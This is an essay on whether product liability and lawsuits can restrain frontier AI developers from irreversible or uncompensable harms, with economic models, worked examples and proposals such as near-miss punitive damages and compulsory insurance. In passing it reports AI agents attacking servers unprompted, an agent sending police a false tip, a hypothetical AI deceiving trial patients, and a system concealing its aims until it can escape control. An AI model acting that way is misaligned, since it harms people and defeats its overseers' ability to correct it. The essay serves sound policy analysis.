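# Do AI developers believe a single mistake could be irreversible, and how can outsiders tell?

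## The argument about irreversible mistakes and the dispute over it

In September 2026 the heads of two leading artificial intelligence companies called for slower development of their own technology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, answered that they could slow down without any new law. He argued that AI companies already have a reason to be careful, because courts can make them pay for the harm their products cause. One reply is that this threat works only if someone is left to sue and someone is left to pay after the accident. If a single mistake could eliminate either one, the company would have no judgment to fear, and the law would have to restrain the company before the mistake.

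The exchange began on Saturday 12 September, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. His second was that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including the servers of the start-up Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company and then agreeing on limits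 to the pace of progress, and he noted that some kinds of agreement between competitors would need the government's help to be legal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same weekend that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

Sacks had replied by the next day. He was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down. He said that they are the frontier, and that if they do not want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), they can agree not to build it. He rejected the rest of the list. He saw no need to suspend antitrust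 law, and thought that doing so would let the companies form a "cartel". He also saw no need for official approval of new models. Josh Marshall's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, in Talking Points Memo, quotes him as writing, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

In a short Substack note of 6 October, the pseudonymous writer City Zero argued against relying on lawsuits. Tort law, under which people sue over injuries, depends on a victim whom money can compensate and a defendant who has the money. If an accident destroys critical infrastructure, kills enough people or changes society for good, both conditions may fail. Even hundreds of billions of dollars may then mean nothing, and knowing exactly who was responsible does not help. The note contains no evidence that such an accident is likely, but its conclusion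 depends only on the accident being possible. If it is, nobody can rely on the threat of a lawsuit alone to prevent it.

### Liability and prior rules

A frontier developer, which people in the field often call a "lab", is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual examples. Many other firms buy access to these models and build products on them, so there may be two or three companies between the developer and a person who is hurt.

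Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A court enforces it after the harm, when the injured person sues. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate*, delivered to a forum of senators in 2023, Mackenzie Arnold lists three functions of liability: compensating victims, correcting markets and pushing companies towards safer designs. Only the third matters much to the dispute between Sacks and the developers. It works because a company that expects to pay for accidents spends money now to avoid them.

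A victim has to show that the defendant was careless under negligence, but not under strict liability. Product liability, the kind Sacks invoked, covers defective goods and is only partly strict in the United States, though people often take it to be strict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that in 1998 the American Law Institute moved design defects to a test that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Judges often follow the institute's guidance almost as if it were statute. By contrast, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, as Constantin notes.

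A prior rule is a legal requirement that a regulator can enforce before any harm occurs, such as a mandatory test, an audit or a licence. Some prior rules are light. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large AI developers to report details of their safety measures, according to MeriTalk. An approval process is much heavier because the company may not release the product until an official approves it. A country can also combine prior rules with tort liability. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* lists the options as public regulation, tort liability or a mixture of both.

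### Catastrophic, existential and irreversible

Speakers in this debate slide between these three words, and the argument about lawsuits comes out differently for each. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to the phrase in his title, which he had found in the current discussion. What, he asks, is similarly bad to extinction? He would rather write risk as a product,

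R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of some hazard, E the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable the exposed thing is. The formula does not settle anything about AI, but it does make a speaker name the hazard and the thing at stake.

A loss is catastrophic if it involves a great many deaths or economic damage on the scale of a national disaster. It is existential if humanity dies out or loses the ability to direct its own future. A mistake is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation or try again.

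Amodei's botnet would be catastrophic by most people's standards, but courts would still be working, and an enormous number of businesses would want to sue. A pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help might kill millions. Those deaths would be irreversible in the everyday sense, yet governments and courts have survived plagues before. Tort law regularly deals with irreversible losses by awarding money. When a husband is wrongfully killed, for example, a court can order the defendant to pay his widow. Some irreversible acts also do no great harm. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can never recall the copies, but the model may be harmless.

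Permanent loss of control is the opposite case, because it could be existential and irreversible without any mass killing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, as writing that if people build superintelligence without better methods of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." He went on, "If that happens then most people could die." Christiano expects the loss of control but describes the deaths only as something that could follow. People might instead live on for generations beside systems that they can neither correct nor switch off. Courts might still exist, but it is hard to see what use their orders would be against a system that nobody can stop.

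The dispute over lawsuits depends on a fourth property, whether the harm is uncompensable, meaning so large or disruptive that no victim could win a judgment for it or collect on one. Extinction is uncompensable. A catastrophe may or may not be, depending on whether the courts still function and on how the damage compares with the company's assets and insurance. The argument may therefore apply to any accident that causes more damage than the company responsible can pay for, even if it falls far short of extinction. But it does not cover every disaster that people would call catastrophic.

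### Where the participants stand

Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already restrain developers, and that requiring official approval would slow them too much. In June he had told a television interviewer that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines in the United States, could make the country lose its AI race with China. He put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, so a few months' wait for each approval would use up much of it.

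The Institute for Law & AI has published an argument that liability is better suited to many AI risks than other policy tools, because federal regulation has its own limits. Andy Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a column for the *Wall Street Journal*, gives an example from cars. BMW and Mercedes both won approval in Germany in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, and both paused them this year. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced the true reason was liability, since a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in that mode and the driver for a crash in a more limited one. If he is right, fear of lawsuits led both companies to pause systems that a regulator had already approved, which supports Sacks's position. But Kessler is guessing at their motive, and a car crash leaves an injured person who can sue and a carmaker that can pay,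 which an irreversible AI mistake might not.

Sacks also assumes that product liability applies to AI models. American courts are unsure whether a model is a product, and developers argue that state product liability laws do not cover them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter rules and wrote the document to promote a model bill, so it has an interest in finding a gap in the law. The White House has proposed narrowing liability in its framework for national AI law, which advises against letting states make a developer pay when someone else breaks the law with its model, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains. If states followed that advice, developers would have little to fear from state courts over deliberate misuse by a hostile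 government or a criminal, which is one of the two broad kinds of disaster that people fear from AI.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, favors lawsuits, as Sacks does, but otherwise agrees with little of Sacks's position. On 17 September he complained that AI executives were announcing the end of the world and asking for an antitrust exemption as their reward, and he proposed making them liable instead. He had pressed the same idea at a Senate hearing in May 2023, where he asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He argued then that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them. He now supports regulation as well as liability, as Gary Marcus writes in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026).

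Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, told Hawley at that 2023 hearing that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing laws predate the technology and leave gaps. His view in 2026 is much the same. He wants companies to pay for the damage they do, and objects only when people use that demand as an argument against regulation. He says aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom Marcus quotes, adds cars, medicines and finance, where the government sets standards, checks compliance and investigates incidents while injured people can still sue. None of this depends on believing that AI could cause human extinction, because slow courts and unclear statutes are a problem for ordinary accidents too.

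Marcus and Sacks disagree about whether a prior rule "supersedes" liability. It need not, but a legislature could write one that does. Sacks's worry has some basis, because the developers have asked for more than tests. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout lists requests for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and federal pre-emption of state laws. Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law, and product liability in the United States is mostly state law. A statute that required federal approval and granted broad pre-emption in return could therefore replace liability, as Sacks warned, unless it left state lawsuits alone.

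Marshall approaches the issue through externalities, the costs that a business imposes on other people and does not pay. He is careful not to side with Sacks, but he thinks liability is a key issue because, he says, the technology industry grew for 25 years while imposing costs it was never properly charged for. Liability is one way to make a business pay such costs. A harm that cannot be compensated is the extreme case of an externality, because the business can never be made to pay for it. A developer's staff would suffer in a global disaster along with everyone else, so they have some reason to be careful even without the threat of lawsuits. But they would bear only a tiny share of the loss, while receiving a large share of the profit from taking the risk.

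The developers want rules that apply before harm occurs, though they differ on how long to wait for them. Altman said that companies should begin to coordinate without waiting for legislation, which is fairly close to what Sacks told them to do. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the chance of disaster is not fixed, and a rule that changes those choices changes the odds. Someone who favors lawsuits could accept this argument and add that the fear of paying damages changes those choices too.

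### Three separate questions

This dispute mixes three questions: whether the argument about lawsuits holds if the risk is real, whether the people who make the argument believe the risk is real, and whether their belief is good evidence that it is.

Suppose a company owns a dam above a town. Its chief engineer warns that the dam could burst, that the company could never pay for the town, and that the state should therefore inspect dams before anyone fills them. If the town is worth more than the company, he is right about payment, even if he made up the danger to cause trouble for a rival with an older dam. If he moves his own family to higher ground, he probably believes his warning, but he may have misread his gauges. If the gauges are accurate and he reads them correctly, his fear is evidence about the dam's condition. But that doesn't show lawsuits are useless, because a small leak that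 floods one cellar might bring the company to court before the dam bursts.

Within a few days in September, Sacks answered each question. His remark about product liability addresses the first. On the second, he described the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the public debate, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. He addressed the danger itself in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, where he suggested that the fears were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic." He could be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. The last two are in tension because only the people in a panic would mean what they say, though a sizeable company could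 include both kinds of people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, addressed both the second and third questions. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in support of Coxon, and he put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, Axios reports. With "earnestly," he is claiming to be sincere. The 10% figure is an estimate of the danger, and it could be far too high or too low even if he is sincere.

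## Why liability may fail after one irreversible error

### How the threat of a lawsuit works

A company can make its product safer by spending more on tests, monitoring or delay. The first dollars usually prevent the most accidents, and each later dollar prevents fewer. Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for what a company spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident after that spending, and h for the harm the accident does. The best level of care makes

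x + p(x)h

as small as possible. Below that level, another dollar of care saves more than a dollar of expected harm. Above it, another dollar saves less than a dollar, and people would be better off spending it on something else.

Strict liability leads a company to that level without any official calculating it. If the company must pay h after every accident, its own costs are also x + p(x)h, so it stops spending on care where society would want it to stop. Under negligence, the court decides how much care was reasonable, and a company that took that much owes nothing. A company that took less care would save a little but have to pay for its accidents, which would cost it more overall.

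Sacks's position rests on this reasoning, and its great strength is that the government doesn't need to know how to make AI safe. Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro Law, made that case in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He said that even the leading labs don't know how to build safe systems, so he wants it to be their job to find out how.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how they treat the decision to do something dangerous at all. A driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call the trip negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to take that risk into account. Weil thinks a court would likewise ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial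 Intelligence*, disagrees. He points out that courts already treat it as negligent to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and he expects them to treat the reckless release of a model the same way. On either view, liability influences a company's decision only if the company expects to pay.

### What stops the payment

To see when it would not pay, add two terms. Let s be the chance that a victim sues and wins, and let A be everything the company could pay with, counting its assets and its insurance. The company's own costs are then

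x + p(x) × s × min(h, A),

where min(h, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. If s is 1 and A is larger than h, the company faces the full cost of its accidents. If s or A is too low, it spends too little on care.

Extinction makes s zero, and so does a disaster that stops the courts from working. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* groups both with a third kind of disaster, one that kills perhaps a million people and bankrupts the company long before it has paid the damages. In the third case the courts stay open, so s may be close to 1, but A is too small to cover the damages.

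Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He will treat that accident as he would a $30,000 one, because he loses everything he has in both. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant should not be built, and might spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, a company under strict liability takes more care the more assets it has, and below a certain level of wealth it takes none.

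Frontier developers are much richer than Shavell's utility, but the harm people fear from them is larger too. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare argues that an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could do more damage than Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion. Developers may also owe less than the harm they cause, because courts sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms when they think an enormous award would be unfair (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

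Insurance could raise A, but a company that cannot pay for the harm it might do has little reason to buy enough insurance. If Shavell's man with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses that would otherwise have fallen on his victims. Full insurance makes a company careful if the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't tell how well a utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them. An insurer of a frontier developer would have to judge training methods that the developer's own staff do not fully understand.

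A developer that wanted full cover could not get it anyway. Weil believes policies now cover at most around $10 billion. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, the market does not insure extreme AI disasters because insurers set prices from a long record of past losses, which AI doesn't have, and because one disaster could cost more than any single insurer's capital. Anthropic has warned investors of much the same limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The shortage already affects ordinary lawsuits. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its litigation might require, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to EconoFact. That may help with a copyright settlement, but it does not increase A, because the money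 already belonged to the company.

The last obstacle is that a victim has to prove the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone whose AI it was. A developer can make proof harder by publishing a model's weights, because nobody logs what people do with the copies, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep a log. Ramakrishnan observes that this rewards the riskier kind of release.

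Courts can make causation easier to prove. In asbestos suits, judges relaxed the usual rules because victims could rarely show whose fibers had made them ill. In *Zuchowicz*, a federal appeals court ruled that if a negligent act raised the risk of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, this was enough to support a finding that the negligence caused it. Judges could treat AI cases the same way, but that would not enable a bankrupt company to pay.

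### A worked example

Suppose a developer's next model might do $10 trillion of harm, the equivalent of a million deaths at the roughly $10 million American regulators assign to a life. The developer has $500 billion in assets and insurance. The chance of the disaster is 1%, and a $20 billion precaution would cut it to 0.5%.

Suppose a $20 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion, so the precaution would be well worth its price to society. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected payment would fall only from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. A developer that cares only about money will not spend $20 billion to save $2.5 billion. It would need $4 trillion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. The saving would shrink to $1.25 billion if victims had only an even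 chance of proving their case, and to nothing if no court survived.

Even $2.5 billion is probably too high. Much of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and they would expect little profit from a company that had just killed a million people. The insurer would bear the insured part of the loss, which would affect the developer only if its premium depended on whether it took the precaution.

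The result depends on the disaster being unlikely. If the precaution cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the developer would save an expected $25 billion and would buy it, even though it could pay for only a twentieth of the harm. Liability is weakest against disasters that are very large and very rare. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance of extinction is above 10% still can't take much comfort from liability, because extinction would leave nobody to pay.

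Negligence does somewhat better than strict liability here. If taking the precaution would clear the developer of blame completely, it would save the whole $5 billion it expected to pay. That is still far below $20 billion. Ramakrishnan favors negligence partly for this reason, and offers an example in which a developer with $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes:

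| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus developer's expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

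Society would want the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better two, but his figures support this only for the advanced regime. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than $60 million. If the court insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk the lawsuit. The economics of choosing between the two rules isn't settled either. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the ranking reverses when care costs money, as most precautions in AI do, and strict liability then produces more care than negligence.

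A limit on what the company can lose also makes it indifferent to how far the damage exceeds that limit. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that could release a model in either of two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, the developer will pick whichever release is more profitable. After a first disaster, a developer awaiting a judgment it can't pay has little left to lose and may take even larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection", a phrase borrowed from finance.

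Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four factors for choosing between lawsuits and prior rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. Two of them apply to the example, and both favor prior rules. But developers understand their models better than any regulator does, which favors liability. A prior rule that required the wrong precaution could waste the $20 billion. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing and that prior rules are urgent.

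### Losing the chance to learn

Courts and engineers both learn from accidents. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the fault and other airlines fix it. Tort law develops in a similar way, as judges decide cases and companies learn what counts as careless. An irreversible error would end this process before anyone could apply what they learned from it.

Lawsuits are slow even for small accidents, as Marcus warned Hawley. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most claims settle before a judge rules on anything. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, adds that lawyers usually draft the settlement without any expert finding out what went wrong. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in selling an alternative, but people have long complained about slow courts. The threat of a lawsuit can also stop a company from investigating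 dangers itself, because a plaintiff may later use its written findings to show that it knew about them.

Insurers learn from losses too. Semafor recounts that after losing heavily on cyber policies in the 2010s, they raised prices, narrowed cover and built better models of the risk. They could do so because the losses were survivable and numerous. An alternative is to imagine the disaster in detail. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a federal terrorism insurance program in which insurers estimate the cost of a scenario, such as a bomb in a shipping container that wrecks a port, and proposes the same exercise for AI. The exercise would help insurers estimate the damage, but it can't show how likely the disaster is or whether a particular safeguard would have prevented it.

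In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that building on a wild area that can never be restored gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Even someone who isn't averse to risk, they found, should count the value of that lost chance. Claude Henry showed in the same year that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

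Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth $100 billion, and a 10% chance of doing $500 billion of permanent damage. Releasing it now is worth $90 billion minus $50 billion, or $40 billion on average. If a year of further tests would cost $10 billion and show whether the model is safe, the developer could wait and release it only if it was. That is worth $80 billion on average, twice as much as releasing it now. But if the developer could recall a bad model for $20 billion before it did any damage, releasing it now would be worth $88 billion on average, which is more than waiting.

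Now suppose the developer keeps all the gains but has only $50 billion to lose. Releasing immediately is worth $85 billion to it and waiting is worth $80 billion, so it releases. Waiting is beneficial because it avoids a loss that would fall mostly on other people, so a judgment-proof company has too little reason to wait.

This argument for delay works only if the year of tests reveals something, and some faults may appear only when millions of people use a model. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the model would have helped to cure a disease, some patients would die before the cure arrived.

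Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can study weak systems as often as they like, but that their methods must work on the first system strong enough to overpower people. If the methods fail on that system, they say, everyone dies and nobody can try again. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. They think that the earlier tests teach engineers something, but that engineers can't know whether those lessons apply to the stronger system until it is too late.

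One reply is that dangerous systems will probably fail in small ways first. The attack on Hugging Face's servers, which alarmed Amodei, is a failure of this kind because it did little damage and everyone learned that something was wrong. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates patients into taking part when it struggles to recruit them honestly. Some of them fall ill and sue. Long before the system could do anything worse, their lawyers and its makers would learn that it will deceive people.

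Weil also sees that this reply could fail, because a system that understood its situation better might serve people faithfully until it had a real chance to escape their control. A reckless system will probably be reckless in small matters too, so people will get many warnings. A system that hides its aims until it can win may give none, and fixing the faults of reckless systems would not show that anyone had fixed this one. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there is only one try depends on this second kind of failure, or at least on a large difference between weak and strong systems. The argument about liability assumes much less. Even if a hundred small accidents come first, a company that could never pay for the large one still has too little reason to prevent it, unless courts make it pay for the near misses.

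### Whether fear of death would do instead

Developers have some reason to avoid causing an extinction even without the threat of a lawsuit, because they would die too. But Weil told AXRP that they would give their own deaths less weight than they ought to give the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of everyone who might have lived later.

Suppose a developer's staff and their close families come to 20,000 people. Valued at $10 million each, their lives are worth $200 billion, so cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point is worth $1 billion to them. For all eight billion people, the same cut is worth $400 trillion. If the cut required a $20 billion precaution, and the staff had to pay for it themselves and cared only about their own families, they would turn it down.

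But the company's shareholders pay for the precaution, not its staff, which makes the objection stronger than it first looks. A chief executive who owned 2% of the company would bear $400 million of the cost, and would buy the precaution only if he valued his life at $80 billion or more. An engineer with very few shares would bear almost none of the cost and might press hard for the precaution. Fear of death could therefore make some people inside a company more careful than its owners would like, if they have a say in the decision.

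Developers would also have to believe in the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release their models may be those that judge them safest, even if that judgment is irrational, and that the threat of lawsuits can't correct this. Fear can't correct it either, because an executive who is sure that his model is harmless has nothing to be afraid of. Some executives who are worried may still accept a small risk of dying because they hope AI will cure diseases that would otherwise kill them.

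Many disasters would leave the developers alive. An engineered pandemic might kill a million people without killing any of the company's staff. This is the $10 trillion case in the worked example, where the company can't pay the damages and its employees have little reason to fear for themselves.

Rivals weaken the motive further. Suppose a developer thinks its next model has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but that if it stops, a rival will soon build a similar model with a 0.8% chance of doing so. Stopping then reduces its staff's own risk of death by only 0.2 percentage points. If they think the rival is careless and its risk is 2%, they are safer going ahead, as long as that keeps the rival from building its model. Their wish to stay alive is then a reason to hurry. Liability, where it works at all, does not have this fault, because a company is liable only for harm it causes and owes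 nothing if it stops and its rival goes on to have the accident.

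## What liability can still do before a catastrophe

No court can award damages after a disaster that nobody survives, but courts and legislatures can act earlier. A court could make a company pay for a risk that a smaller accident has exposed, or order it to stop before anyone is hurt. A legislature could require insurance or make rival companies share the cost. Defenders of liability have worked out all of these schemes in some detail, and some address part of the argument about irreversible errors.

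### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while someone can still pay. If an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, and the accident shows a risk of something far worse, the company would owe damages for both. In his hypothetical example, an AI system tricks patients into a clinical trial. The patients would recover their own losses and, on top of that, punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same fault might have caused.

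*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives his formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the uncompensable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the company trained or released the system. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is all the compensable harm expected from the system. In the last fraction, E_P measures how much a precaution against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if a precaution that halves such injuries would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

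The developer with $500 billion has a model with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. If nobody could collect anything after that disaster, N is $100 billion. If there is a 10% chance of a near miss, the court has to charge $1 trillion when one happens, because nine times out of ten there won't be one to charge for. The developer can pay only half of that, so its expected payment is $50 billion, against expected harm of $100 billion. The scheme therefore falls short, but it still improves the developer's incentives a great deal, because $50 billion is ten times what it would expect to pay if courts stayed open and it could be sued only after the disaster.

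The shortfall also affects which precautions the developer will buy. Suppose it can spend $20 billion on any one of three:

| Precaution | Chance of a near miss | Damages owed for a near miss | Expected payment if the developer could pay in full | Expected payment with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Halves the risk of both disaster and near misses | 5% | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
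| Halves the risk of disaster only | 10% | $500 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Halves the risk of near misses only | 5% | $2 trillion | $100 billion | $25 billion |

A developer that could pay in full would gain nothing by suppressing near misses without making the disaster less likely. A developer with $500 billion would save $25 billion that way, but nothing by preventing the disaster alone. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that companies might remove the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe. He hoped the term for how closely an injury is associated with the catastrophe would discourage this. But when there is only one kind of near miss, E_P and E_A are equal, so the term makes no difference.

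Punitive damages would work better if near misses were more frequent. If the chance of a near miss were 20%, the developer would owe $500 billion, which it has. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times larger than the most a company and its insurers can pay. With only ten, as in this example, he doubts that punitive damages would deter the most extreme risks.

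Events in 2026 suggest that AI systems often misbehave on a small scale. Four nonprofits that sued the developers in November list many cases in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and cite reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. But few of the known cases would support much of a lawsuit, because if nobody has lost anything, there is no plaintiff to claim punitive damages. For example, *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which they took for spam and never investigated.

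Courts would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe and estimate whether the model could and would do each one. The total would be a minimum, because the evaluators would miss some. An honest disagreement over whether the risk was 1% or 0.1% would change the award tenfold. For C_T, Weil suggests that courts could use the harm actually done. In the example, that would reduce the award to $100 billion, which the developer could pay. But the developer would then expect to pay only $10 billion for $100 billion of expected harm.

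Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such estimates would vary so much between courts that a company might do better to spend money on lawyers than on safety. He adds that the scheme may violate the constitutional right to due process. American courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than the courts to adopt his plan.

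### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes collecting the money before any accident. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a government program that covers disasters and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay respondents more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, a technique that rewards honesty as long as respondents expect most others to be honest. It could also ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

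In the example, the developer would have to pay a fee of $100 billion, or $50 billion if it first halved the risk of disaster, so it would buy the $20 billion precaution. It can afford the $100 billion fee, though it could never pay a $1 trillion judgment. The scheme also works without a near miss, and it would influence the developer even if the disaster left nobody to compensate. But it depends on the experts being roughly right about a risk that has no track record, and Trout says the survey method needs more testing.

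Weil would require companies to buy private insurance before training or releasing an advanced model, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A company would then have to persuade an outsider that its model was reasonably safe. This is most useful when the company's executives are overconfident or don't expect any near misses.

Insurers can cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that they could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages, which is one five-hundredth of the $10 trillion harm in the example. If the law required $10 trillion of cover, no company could buy it, and the requirement would amount to a ban. If it required $20 billion, the insurer would have no more reason than the developer to care about damage above that amount. Insurers are also backing away from AI, and *The Insurance Industry's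 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build up the market.

The United States faced a similar shortage with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the operator of a nuclear plant could owe. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a cap for AI developers too, combined with strict liability that falls on them alone. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, and bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway. Weil replies that a cap makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims, not to prevent the disaster. Trout points out that nuclear operators could not lower their indemnity fees by running their plants more carefully, because the government based the fees on each plant's maximum power output.

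In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed a mutual insurer that the frontier developers would fund together. It would enforce safety standards, investigate incidents and pool research. It might judge the risks better than an ordinary insurer, but most of its money would come from the same few companies.

### Strict liability and Europe's new rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does $1 billion of property damage. The harm could come from one event or build up over any 12 months. Victims would not have to prove a defect. If one developer built on another's model, a victim could collect full damages from either, and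 the two developers would then divide the cost. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

At $10 million a life, 100 deaths come to $1 billion, so the bill's thresholds for deaths and property damage are about equal. For the developer in the example, the bill would matter most for disasters costing between $1 billion and $500 billion. Above that range, the developer still could not pay. Below it, the institute would leave victims with their existing claims, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not qualify. The bill would make developers more careful about many serious accidents, but it would not solve the problem of uncompensable harm.

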